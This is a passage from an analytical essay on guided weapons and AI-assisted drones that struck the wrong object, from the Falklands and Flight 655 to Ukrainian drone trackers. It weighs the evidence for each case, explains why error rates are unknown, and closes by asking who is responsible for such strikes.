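On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft attacked a British carrier group with two Exocets, French anti-ship missiles with active radar seekers. The missiles hit the container ship Atlantic Conveyor. Brooks (2022), who had served as an officer on the ship, reconstructs the attack in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* from the Board of Inquiry's report, ships' logs and letters from witnesses. The pilots climbed twice to use their radar, saw two large ships behind a smaller one, and chose the largest, which Brooks concludes was probably the carrier HMS Hermes.

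The pilots had marked an echo, and the missiles received its position. *The Exocet Threat* explains that an Exocet flew to those coordinates without further help from the aircraft. The pilots released the missiles about 30 miles out, and the missiles flew at about 10 miles a minute. Brooks estimates that the seekers switched on about 5 miles from the expected position, with about 30 seconds left. A ship at 25 knots moves about a mile in the two and a half minutes before that, so the seekers had to search an area around that position.

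The frigate HMS Ambuscade, which lay in the missiles' path, fired chaff, a cloud of reflecting material that returns a strong radar echo. Brooks thinks the seekers briefly locked onto the chaff, lost it after flying through it, and searched again. Hermes and the container ship Atlantic Conveyor were ahead of them. Hermes was bow-on and trailing chaff, while the Atlantic Conveyor had no chaff and was turning her side toward the missiles. One or both seekers locked onto the Atlantic Conveyor. A lookout on Hermes saw a missile coming straight at the carrier: "Suddenly it bore to the right and hit Atlantic Conveyor."

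Fire destroyed the ship and nearly all her cargo. Twelve men died, nine of them merchant seamen, according to The London Gazette (1982).

The Ministry of Defence convened its Board of Inquiry on 21 June. *Atlantic Conveyor*, a web history of the ship, says the board was to find out what more could have saved her after the hit, so the seekers' behaviour was apparently not its main question. The ships had agreed to turn end-on to any Exocets to reduce their radar echo. These missiles came from a bearing of 310 degrees, so the Atlantic Conveyor needed to steer 130 degrees to show them her stern. The board's report recorded that Hermes ordered her to turn to 040 degrees, exactly side-on to them. Brooks considers this order important and suggests a slip in the signal, since "port 04" would have meant a turn of 40 degrees to the left, from her course of 170 degrees to the correct 130.

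The order is better established than its effect. A ship turning left from 170 to 040 degrees passes through 130, where she briefly shows the missiles only her stern. How much of her side the seekers could detect depends on how far she had turned when they searched. Brooks infers from the smoke and the wind that she was close to 040 when the missiles hit, but this doesn't establish her heading during the search.

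Accounts also conflict over which ship the pilots designated. The British admiral, Sandy Woodward, thought they had fired at Ambuscade, the first warship they met. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* catalogue entry for a situation report that Hermes sent that day describes two Exocets fired at Hermes. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 25 April 1983 vol 41 cc264-5W* (1983), a defence minister, Peter Blaker, told Parliament that the pilots had fired at the carrier group, without naming a ship. He said the missiles failed to acquire a warship and locked onto the Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area. *F47 HMS Coventry MV Atlantic Conveyor sunk* reports that one missile hit and that little is known about the other.

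The disagreement over which ship the pilots marked affects what kind of failure this was. If the largest echo on their screens came from the Atlantic Conveyor, the missiles hit the ship the pilots had marked, and the mistake was the pilots'. Brooks thinks the echo more likely came from Hermes, because she was longer and bulkier and both ships presented the same aspect to the aircraft. He and Woodward agree that the missiles searched for a new target after the chaff.

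By Brooks's count, Argentina had one air-launched Exocet left after the attack. Argentine aircraft attacked the carrier group again five days later. The London Gazette's account mentions several missiles but records no hit on a ship.

### The gun that hit the towing aircraft, 1996

On 4 June 1996, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise west of Hawaii. The destroyer's crew was supposed to shoot at the target with a Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that uses its own radar to find and track approaching aircraft and missiles. The gun shot down the Intruder instead. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew rescued them.

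According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the crew was meant to identify the jet first and then find and engage the target, which was made of radar-reflecting material so that the gun could lock onto it more easily. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on unofficial sources, puts the aircraft's speed at 340 knots and the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. At that speed, the target passes any given point 31 to 34 seconds after the aircraft, so an order to fire given half a minute too soon comes while the aircraft is where the target should be. The gun fired 50 rounds a second, so nobody had time to correct the mistake once it opened fire.

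The day after Japanese forces accidentally shot down a U.S. Navy plane in 1996, The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* reported that a Japanese navy official suspected a mechanical problem. Japan's Defense Agency rejected that explanation in October. It found that the gunnery officer had ordered the crew to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for missing the error, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). In Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues*, the head of Japan's navy also blamed the crew and ruled out mechanical failure.

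This accident belongs with the human errors, even though a radar aimed the gun. The published findings don't support calling it a track swap, because they contain no mention of the radar locking onto the small towed target and then switching to the large aircraft. If the crew fired too early, the radar may never have followed the target.

### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, 2001

On 4 October 2001, Ukrainian forces near Feodosia in Crimea fired an S-200, a large anti-aircraft missile, at a target drone. The missile's standard seeker is semi-active, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine demonstrates S-200 launches*.

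How the missile lost the drone is unclear. *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001* (Aviation Safety Network) states that it missed the drone and homed in on an airliner. According to StrategyPage (2001), a different missile had already destroyed the drone, so the S-200 found no target and searched for one. StrategyPage is the weaker source, but it also reports that the manufacturer considered such retargeting possible, though it was not supposed to happen.

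The airliner was a Tu-154 flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk at 11,100 metres. The missile exploded about 15 metres above it, and all 78 people on board died.

The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents for a group of former Soviet states, concluded that the warhead of an S-200 launched near Feodosia had struck the plane. Flight International reported that investigators had recovered a section of fuselage full of holes and what appeared to be missile parts, and mentioned reports of explosive traces on victims' clothing. A pilot had asked over the radio, "where did it hit?" In Interfax's *No need to collect more proof of Ukrainian air defense's guilt*, a member of the state commission said that shore radar had confirmed the missile's path and that a mathematical model of the flight's last stage also indicated a hit. He saw no need to raise the wreck from a depth of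 2,500 metres. He blamed the launch safety system, the organisation of the exercise and the skill of the people on duty.

Ukraine at first denied that its missile was involved. Within days the head of its security council said an unintentional hit could be the cause, ABC News' *Russian and Ukrainian Officials* reported. In November 2001, according to Flight International, Ukraine flew another Tu-154 along the same route and ran a computer test of how the strike could have happened. Between 2003 and 2005 Ukraine paid victims' relatives $15.6 million, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv court rejects S7 Airlines appeal*.

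Ukrainian courts nevertheless rejected claims for further compensation. *Ukrainian Court Decides Missile Not Behind Crash* (The Moscow Times) reports that, in a case brought by four Israeli families, a Kyiv appeal court upheld a ruling that the committee's findings did not prove a missile hit, though it did not itself consider the cause of the crash. In the airline's own case, the court left in place a ruling that went further and found that Ukraine's military had no involvement, according to *Kiev court dismissed appeal about the 2001's Tu-154 accident* (Avionews).

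The Ukrainian government's lawyer, Andriy Kozlov, objected that the committee's documents contained launch times that differed by between a few seconds and a minute. A missile flying at one kilometre a second covers 60 kilometres in a minute, so a discrepancy of that size leaves a significant gap in any reconstruction of its path. Kozlov also said that the metal balls in the victims' bodies varied, while those in such warheads are usually identical. He said nobody had found missile parts at the site, which conflicts with what Russian investigators had told reporters.

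Another of his objections is weaker. He saw a contradiction between the statements that the crew had lost control of the missile and that radar had followed the plane until the warhead exploded. Both can be true of a missile with a semi-active seeker, because if the battery's own radar was still illuminating the airliner, the missile could home on the reflection even if nobody intended it to.

Shrapnel holes, warhead fragments and shore radar make a missile by far the best explanation for the crash, but they don't show why the seeker began following the airliner.

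### The Il-20 off Syria, 2018

On 17 September 2018 a Syrian S-200 shot down a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft off the Syrian coast and killed all 15 people on board. Syrian crews were firing at Israeli F-16s that had just attacked a site near Latakia.

Russia's defence ministry said that the Syrians had designated an F-16, but that the Israeli pilots had used the Il-20 as cover and the missile had homed on the Il-20 because it gave a larger radar echo. The ministry also complained that Israel had warned it only about a minute before the attack. Israel's military replied that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the Syrians launched the missile, and that the Syrian crews had fired without making sure no Russian aircraft were in the air.

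The Russian and Israeli accounts of the Il-20 shootdown imply different failures. In Russia's account, the missile lost an F-16 and its seeker locked onto the Il-20 instead, as in the Black Sea accident. In Israel's account, no F-16 was close enough to designate, and the Syrian crew may have designated the Il-20, believing it was Israeli. Both governments presented radar data to support their timing, but they held no joint inquiry. The Syrian battery's recordings would best settle the question, but they never became public.

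A camera seeker might do better than the S-200 at telling an F-16 from a four-engined propeller aircraft, because the two look very different even when the wrong one returns the stronger radar echo. But two trucks in a convoy look much more alike, and smoke that hides a truck from a camera hardly affects radar.

### A reused track number, 1988

People can also confuse one object with another while their weapons work properly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at what its crew thought was an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter. The missiles destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, and killed all 290 people on board.

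The combat system on Vincennes, Aegis, gave every aircraft a track number. It first numbered the airliner 4474, but a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had numbered the same aircraft 4131. When the linked computers matched the two tracks, they kept 4131, and the system then gave 4474 to a distant American naval aircraft that was descending. The airliner was climbing, but according to a widely repeated reconstruction, the captain of Vincennes asked what 4474 was doing and was told that it was descending, as an attacker would.

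The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used data recorded by Aegis. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code while men in the control room were reporting a descending fighter. The investigators found that the system had worked as designed, and they attributed the false reports mainly to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The reused number could also explain at least one of those reports, but recordings of aircraft can't show which number an officer had in mind when he asked a question.

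Iran called the shooting deliberate and brought a case at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to victims' families without accepting liability. Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, publicly disagreed with the navy and blamed the cruiser's aggressiveness.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had faults at the same time, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day, according to one account of the Navy's report. Crews relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed.

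### A description that fitted the wrong building, 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing at least 42 people. Its crew was supposed to strike an Afghan intelligence service building a few hundred metres away, which American and Afghan forces believed the Taliban had occupied.

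US Central Command's redacted report, published in April 2016, found that the crew had moved the aircraft farther out because of a missile threat. When they entered the correct coordinates from there, the sensors pointed to an open field. The crew then looked nearby for a building that matched the description they had received by radio, and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its closer orbit, the coordinates led to the intended building, but the crew trusted the description instead.

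MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to the US military before the attack, and its staff telephoned officials while the gunship was firing. Central Command disciplined 16 people and said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. MSF rejected that reasoning and asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place.

The crew had lost the position, so they widened the search and accepted the candidate that best matched a stored description, much as a tracker does when it re-acquires a target. The description was too general to exclude the hospital.

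### Where people and seekers differ

Evidence of the mistake was available in Kunduz and aboard Vincennes. The gunship's coordinates were for a different building, and the cruiser's recordings showed the aircraft climbing. The Exocets and the S-200 had no second source of information, such as a list of ships in the area or an airline timetable, so more time would not have helped their seekers. The gunship crew fired for about half an hour, and anyone who questioned the target during that time could have stopped the attack.

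A mistaken belief can lead people to misread new evidence as support for it, much as a corrupted target model can keep a tracker on the wrong object. Once the men in the cruiser's control room expected a fighter, they reported a descent that their screens didn't show. A rule that requires checking a second source can correct this kind of error only if people stop when the sources disagree.

The human cases also fall outside the definition of a wrong-object strike in one respect, because the gunship hit the building its crew had marked. The target's identity was lost earlier, between the people who requested the strike and the crew that carried it out. An investigator with only the gunship's targeting picture would see a steady aim throughout and might conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

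### What an inquiry needs

| Case | Main evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Conveyor | Ships' logs, a recorded order, witnesses | Which echo the pilots marked, and what the seekers received |
| A-6 Intruder | Surviving crews and the intact ship | What the gun's radar was following before it fired |
| Flight 1812 | Wreckage, bodies, shore radar, a radio call | Why the seeker followed the airliner |
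| Il-20 | Russian and Israeli radar data | What the Syrian crew had designated |
| Flight 655 | Aegis recordings and interviews | What the captain meant by 4474 |
| Kunduz | The gunship's recordings and interviews | Details in the unpublished video and the redacted pages |

The strongest findings come from the two cases in which a machine recorded data continuously and investigators could compare the recording with what people said at the time. Without the Aegis data, investigators might have accepted as fact the ship's crew's reports of a descending fighter, because no one in the cockpit survived to contradict them.

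Holes and metal balls in the wreckage can identify the kind of warhead that exploded, but they look the same whether the crew marked the airliner by mistake or the seeker found it after losing the drone. Only a timed record of what the crew designated and what the seeker then followed can separate those causes, and the clocks must agree. In the Black Sea case, a discrepancy of up to a minute between clocks gave Ukraine's lawyer one of his stronger arguments.

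Someone other than the unit that fired should also hold a copy of the radar track. Sergei Balabanov, a retired Ukrainian counter-intelligence officer, told Komsomolskaya Pravda that the head of the 2001 exercise had cited a psychic who "saw" the missile fall into the water. Russia's Investigative Committee republished the interview, so the story comes through one side of the dispute. A radar track held by a neutral party would have ruled out such a claim.

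When a small attack drone explodes, the blast usually destroys the data stored on its computer. If the drone had sent back its starting picture and short updates on its tracking box, some evidence that the tracker switched to another object would survive even if the last second were missing.

Investigators may have good records without sharing them. Visitors to Kew can read the Atlantic Conveyor board's submission, but it is not online, according to The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict*. The National Archives lists statements from witnesses with surnames E to L as closed.

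## Field reports from drones and how often the lock goes wrong

Radar guided nearly all the weapons in those accidents. Public inquiries are even rarer for weapons that track an image, and the evidence comes from test reports, journalists in Ukraine, short video clips and manufacturers' own figures. It includes a few strikes that probably hit the wrong object, but no reliable figure for how often this happens.

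### Mavericks in the Gulf War

The infrared version of the American Maverick missile was a forerunner of today's camera drones. Its seeker turns small temperature differences into a television-like picture on a cockpit screen, and its tracker can lock onto objects hotter or colder than their surroundings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Many Battles of Maverick*.

US forces launched 5,278 Mavericks of all types in the 1991 war. One, fired from an A-10 attack aircraft, destroyed a US Marine armoured vehicle, killing seven Marines and wounding two. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* states that the missile "apparently lost its lock" on an Iraqi target. According to Time, the Marine vehicle stood between the aircraft and an Iraqi tank, and the Marine vehicle's hot exhaust diverted the missile.

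If Time was right, the lock moved to a hotter object, which makes this a wrong-object strike in the strict sense. But the magazine qualified its account with "apparently", and the vehicle lay in the missile's path, so a missile that lost its lock and fell short could have hit it without locking onto anything new.

One known case in 5,278 launches is about 0.02 percent, but this is a minimum. That case was investigated because it killed seven Marines. If another missile left one Iraqi tank for the truck beside it, observers would probably have recorded a hit or an ordinary miss. The count for HARM missiles, which steer toward radar transmitters, is also a minimum. At least four of more than 1,000 switched to American radars on their way to Iraqi ones, and their strikes on two ground sites killed one Marine and wounded three. If other HARMs switched from one Iraqi radar to another, the Americans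 had little reason to notice.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) evaluated the air campaign as a whole. GAO examined Maverick among other munitions, but its analysis centred on strategic targets, partly because the military had documented the damage to those best. Apart from mobile Scud launchers and ground forces, every type of strategic target was a fixed object in a known place. This limits what the evaluation can show about locks shifting to the wrong object, because a bunker, unlike a tank in a column, rarely has similar objects next to it.

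Pilots also told GAO that they sometimes couldn't tell whether a presumed target was a tank or a truck, which can lead them to misidentify it before the lock. Even in the early 1980s, GAO had trouble getting evidence about the infrared Maverick. It obtained the data from the missile's operational tests, but no report on the earlier developmental tests was available, and its auditors couldn't interview the pilots because they couldn't promise confidentiality.

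### StormBreaker and the "secondary target"

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has published more about StormBreaker, a 250-pound glide bomb also called SDB II. Its seeker combines radar, an infrared camera and a laser sensor. In its main mode, the bomb receives updates on the target's position during flight from the launching aircraft or someone else. The seeker then finds the target and identifies it as a wheeled or tracked vehicle.

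| Test series | Weapons | Successes | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided test flights, as of 2016 | 19 | 15 | One strike on the "secondary target", three failures |
| Guided test flights, as of 2017 | 22 | 19 | Three failures |
| Government tests in harder conditions, 2016 to 2018 | 31 | 25 | Six failures |
| Operational tests, 2018 to 2019 | 59 | 45 | Nine failures, five tests that didn't count |

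DOT&E's *SDB II* for fiscal year 2016 mentions the strike on the secondary target but doesn't describe that target. If it was a vehicle that the testers had placed near the intended one, the weapon hit the wrong object in one of 19 test flights. With so few flights, the true rate could be from about 0.1 to 26 percent.

A year later, DOT&E no longer listed that strike. Three more flights had added four successes, so the testers had either reclassified an earlier flight or replaced its result with that of a repeat flight. Both are normal in a development programme, but either one removes the result most relevant to wrong-object strikes.

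The later tests were harder and included decoys and "confuser" targets meant to make vehicles harder for the bomb to classify. DOT&E reported in 2018 that seven of the first 31 bombs in the operational tests had not hit the intended target as planned. Three of the seven had received no position updates or corrupted ones, and in two of those three cases the target was outside the seeker's view. A seeker looking at the wrong patch of ground can lock onto something else or fail to lock at all, and the published account doesn't record which happened.

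In the full series of 59, DOT&E attributed three of the nine failures to problems with the algorithms or the seeker, again without stating what the bombs struck. The row for that series counts bombs that worked reliably in flight, not hits. Testers also found that ground controllers who didn't know their radio kits well had passed incorrect targeting data to the weapon. Such data may lead a bomb to strike the wrong thing even if its seeker works perfectly.

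The fuller evaluation is in a classified report from July 2020, according to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*. A further test in early 2024 exposed a fault in the targeting software, but DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)* doesn't describe the fault. Safety limits at the test ranges also prevent testers from trying everything the weapon can do. So the public can't learn how often the bomb locks onto the wrong vehicle, even after years of official testing.

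### A lone vehicle in a field

NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes a module that adds a target lock to other manufacturers' drones. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test in western Ukraine in which an employee drove a black S.U.V. along fields while a pilot followed it with an unarmed drone.

The pilot moved a cursor over the vehicle on his screen, selected "pixel lock" and took his hands off the controls. The drone dived from about 65 metres until it was almost at the windshield, where he took over and steered it away. He repeated this from more than 150 metres. For the next half hour the driver manoeuvred, and the drone closed in each time after the pilot locked on. At one point the pilot turned the drone toward the van he was sitting in, and the option to lock onto the van appeared on his screen too.

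The test was easy, as The New York Times pointed out. The vehicle moved slowly in daylight with nothing blocking the view, and there was no traffic or row of parked cars where the software could have switched to a similar vehicle. The test therefore shows that the software could follow one moving car and steer toward it, but gives almost no information about wrong-object strikes. It was also small. If there were 20 dives without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

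The module's range grew from 400 metres in early versions to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. At 30 metres a second, that lengthens the lock from about 13 seconds to 67. If failures occurred at random, averaging one a minute as in the earlier example, the chance of a lock lasting to the end would fall from 80 to 33 percent. NORDA's actual failure rate isn't public, but at any fixed rate, a lock five times as long has about five times as many failures on average.

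The company had supplied more than 50,000 modules to frontline units by the end of 2025. If each one made a single attack and one lock in a hundred ended on the wrong object, about 500 attacks would strike the wrong object. A test of a few dozen dives couldn't detect a rate that low, even with other cars in the field.

### A mark that moves to the nearest car

Some systems also adjust the operator's mark. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that his guidance system had a "memory bank" of motorcycles, cars and other objects from its training. He said that if he placed his mark some way from a car during the approach, the system would adjust to the car.

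The syndicated text gives the distance as "2-3 kilometres", which is hard to accept. In a camera with 32 pixels per degree, a car 2.5 kilometres away is about three pixels long. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS study based on dozens of interviews, reports that such software recognises targets at an average range of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. It is also unclear whether the distance is from the point to the car or from the drone to the car. Mex may have meant 2 or 3 metres, which would make the remark unsurprising, but that is a guess.

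At any distance, the software in his account changes what the operator marked. This helps when the pilot's hand shakes and only the car he wants is in view, but it has a drawback when there are two cars. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 metres long, stand on a road with their centres 10 metres apart. The pilot aims at one, and his mark varies along the road with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The drone then flies exactly to the final aim point.

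| | Hits the car he meant | Hits the other car | Hits the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone flies to his mark | 35% | 5% | 60% |
| The software moves the mark to the nearer car | 84% | 16% | 0% |

The adjustment more than doubles the correct hits and triples the wrong ones. A pilot could notice that the cursor had settled on the wrong car and mark the target again, but only while the video link still worked. The object classes in the memory bank also matter. ZIR, one of the Ukrainian products that CSIS examined, can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery.

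### Reviews from the front

In 2025 Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko, journalists from Oboronka, a Ukrainian project that covers the defence industry, asked soldiers, manufacturers and officials why guided drones had not become common. They report in *Robot war is delayed* that the drones perform very well on the training ground but unevenly in combat.

One manufacturer, who had tested the guidance technology for almost two years, said it worked "mediocrely" for nearly everyone. The manufacturer considered it adequate on long-range fixed-wing drones, but said that on quadcopters it handled moving targets badly and the cameras were too poor to recognise a target at 500 metres. Brave1, the Ukrainian state's defence technology cluster, also blamed the cameras for faulty locks. It added that operators couldn't direct a drone to a particular point, such as a weak spot on a tank.

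An anonymous drone operator was more positive. He said guidance helped him when hills or the curve of the Earth cut the radio link. Even when a drone "does not hit the target exactly", he thought his chances would have been much lower without it. Igor Raikov, a platoon commander, said the Russians hid their equipment so well that only a person could find and mark it. VGI-9, a company that writes guidance software, blamed competitors who showed the army unfinished products and damaged the whole market's reputation.

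None of these people described a drone that struck the wrong vehicle. They complained of drones that can't lock, can't hold a moving target or hit imprecisely. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that wrong-object strikes were rare, because several of the speakers sell the systems and an operator who loses video may never learn what his drone hit. A tracker is also most likely to drift off its target when the camera is poor and the target is moving.

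A captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade who integrates new technology into the unit, along with other technicians, told The New York Times that newer weapons of this kind tend to be brittle and less accurate than ones under skilled human control.

### The box that disappeared from Lancet videos

The clearest public example of a weapon locking onto the wrong object involves the Lancet, a Russian attack drone. In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then diverted at the last minute and struck a pile of debris, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The institute describes this as one of several faults in the drone's automatic lock in late 2023 and early 2024.

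The lock appears to slide or jump to the background, but the cause isn't clear from the clip. An operator might have taken over and steered badly, or the steering might have failed while the lock stayed on the vehicle. The drone's record of its tracking box would show which happened.

Two weeks later, the journalist David Hambling argued in Forbes that Russia had switched the feature off. Since the autumn, many Lancet videos had shown a box around the target and the words "target locked", but he found neither in the most recent two weeks of videos. Breaking Defense asked three specialists about his analysis for *The revolution that wasn't*, and all thought it plausible or probable. One of them, Alexander Kott, formerly chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation could exist.

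Russia could instead have kept the lock and removed the box from the operator's display, or from the videos before publishing them. Two weeks is also a short period, and units choose which videos to post. Even when the box was visible, Breaking Defense noted, viewers could not tell whether the software was steering the drone or only highlighting the target for a human pilot. Hambling's reading still fits the other evidence, including the debris clip, better than the alternatives do. If he was right, the manufacturer or the army had seen enough failures to withdraw the feature, but neither has published how many.

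### Claims of a fourfold gain

The published success rates come from people with an interest in the systems, or from researchers who interviewed them.

| Claim | Who makes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises from 10–20% to 70–80% | CSIS | Interviews with officials and manufacturers |
| Hits rise from 20% to 80% | The founder of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules | Preliminary results from one brigade |
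| Hit rates rise two to five times | The Fourth Law | The company's own statement |
| Successful AI-guided strikes rise tenfold during 2026 | Ukraine's defence ministry | A count of strikes |

The CSIS figures are consistent with each other. If one drone in nine succeeds, an army needs an average of nine per target, and if three in four succeed, it needs 1.3. CSIS reports that the number of drones used per target fell from eight or nine to one or two. But both sets of figures may come from the same interviews, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

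The definition of success is less clear. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target. A drone that hits the truck beside the designated one might count as a success, depending on the size of that radius and who is counting.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, gave his figures to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. He said the main improvement is that the software recognises a vehicle as it passes through shadows or along a tree line, where a lock on a set of pixels would lose it. This would reduce drift onto the background but wouldn't help the software tell one truck from another of the same type. Azhnyuk didn't give the number of flights. A brigade that receives new equipment may also get better training or choose easier targets, which could affect the figures. Kateryna Bondar,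 who wrote the CSIS study, told the newspaper she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

A gain from 20 to 80 percent doesn't reveal how many drones hit the wrong object. Most of the old failures were probably drones that jamming brought down before they reached anything. A lock that carries those drones to the end produces more correct hits, and can produce more wrong ones as well. Consider two invented brigades that each launch 100 drones and truthfully report a success rate of 80 percent:

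| Outcome | Brigade A | Brigade B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the designated object | 80 | 80 |
| Hit another object | 1 | 15 |
| Hit nothing | 19 | 5 |

Of the drones that hit something, about 1 percent in brigade A hit the wrong object, compared with about 16 percent in brigade B. If brigade B counted every explosion on a vehicle as a success, it would report a 95 percent success rate and look better than brigade A.

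The ministry's figure is a count, so if the number of attempts also rose tenfold, the success rate didn't change. The use of guided drones was growing fast from a low base. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine contracted for in 2024 definitely had such guidance, although Bondar cautioned that the real total might be much higher.

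In September 2026 the ministry also ran tests in which each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, lock onto it and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the tests. They were harder than NORDA's field exercise because they ended in an impact and set a minimum distance. A year earlier, a manufacturer had told Oboronka that drone cameras failed to recognise targets at that distance. The report gives no pass rate and mentions no second vehicle. If there was only one, the tests couldn't show whether a drone would switch to a similar vehicle.

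### Zaporizhzhia, where nobody marked an object

On 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched a small fixed-wing drone with about five others toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had no radio link to their operators. Onboard software selected the aim point, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

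The deaths in this strike don't belong in a count of locks that moved from one object to another, because the operators had chosen only an area and a type of object, as a crew does with the Brimstone missile in its indirect mode. As far as the published evidence shows, the software didn't choose the apartment building. The drone flew into it on the way to something else. If an operator had marked a propane tank as the target, the drone could have hit the same wall even with its tracker working perfectly, and that would have been a wrong-object strike.

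Bondar called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The case is unusually well documented because investigators recovered small computers with unencrypted data from two of the drones. The data included the terrain images used for navigation and the types of object the software was trained to attack. This establishes how the drone worked but not which object the software detected in its last seconds, so the tanks are only the most likely aim point.

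### Why nobody knows the rate

Investigators seldom get such a computer and seldom look for one after an ordinary attack on a military vehicle. Most of what people know about the outcome comes from video.

The attacking drone's own video often stops before impact, and the operator can't correct an error without a link. Error rates based only on complete recordings are therefore too low. Suppose a unit makes 100 attacks. In 40 of them the link lasts to the end, operators correct most mistakes, and one drone hits the wrong object. In the other 60 the link fails, and six drones hit the wrong object. A reviewer who watches the 40 complete videos would estimate an error rate of 2.5 percent, when the true rate is 7 percent.

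A second drone overhead can show what the attacking drone hit after its link drops. In one attack that The New York Times describes, a drone called Bumblebee lost its link as it descended on a building near the Russian border, and another drone filmed it hitting an outside wall. The footage confirmed that it had hit the right building, but nobody could tell whether any soldiers were harmed. Small units don't always have a second drone to spare, and from above it can be hard to tell one covered truck from another.

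Published clips are a worse sample than a unit's own archive. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks, 100 of which hit the wrong object, and publishes one in five of its correct hits and one in 100 of its errors. A viewer would find one error among 181 clips. The opposing side has the reverse incentive and will publish whatever embarrasses its enemy. Neither side's clips can be used to estimate the error rate, however many there are.

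A clip of an explosion may not show a hit either. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024), citing the British research institute RUSI, reports that a Ukrainian artillery officer had seen his own gun "destroyed" by Lancet drones online several times while it remained intact. Someone had counted those strikes as successes, and only a person at the gun could correct the record. Attackers usually can't check in person, because most targets are in territory the other side holds.

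Failures are just as hard to classify by cause. A drone that doesn't hit its target may have lost power, hit a net or a tree, been jammed, or followed the wrong vehicle. Units that need to decide how many drones to send next have little reason to separate these causes. DOT&E did separate them for StormBreaker, using instruments on the bomb and the range, but its public accounts don't identify the object that was struck.

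The same gap makes accusations hard to test. Russian claims that AI-guided Hornet drones have struck buses are unverified. Even proof that a Hornet hit a bus would not show whether the operator marked the bus, the tracker switched to it, or the software shifted a loosely placed mark onto it. Ukraine has a strong military reason not to release recordings that reveal how its guidance behaves.

Even a carefully measured error rate would soon be out of date. One developer told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that he releases new software every few weeks, and NORDA was on its fifth version by the summer of 2025. More than 100 Ukrainian companies were then involved in making drones with machine vision, using different cameras and computers, so an error rate for one version of one product would be a poor guide to the others.

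## Who chose the object that was struck

Suppose a complete record of an attack shows that an operator marked an army truck, the video link failed, and the tracker then switched to a bus 30 metres behind the truck. Nobody had judged the bus to be a target, and the operator may even have noticed it and decided to leave it alone.

The operator's judgement about acceptable damage to the surroundings doesn't justify the strike either. Under the laws of war, an attack may harm civilians if the expected harm isn't excessive compared with the expected military gain. An operator might therefore accept damage to a car parked beside the truck in order to destroy the truck. If the weapon hits the car instead, the truck survives and the attack doesn't achieve the gain that justified the damage.

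When a weapon loses its target and hits another object, the strike could count as an ordinary weapon failure, as when a shell lands off target. It could also count as a selection the machine made, or as a risk accepted by whoever released the weapon. More than one of these readings can be true of the same strike, but they bring in different rules and make different people responsible.

### A stray shell

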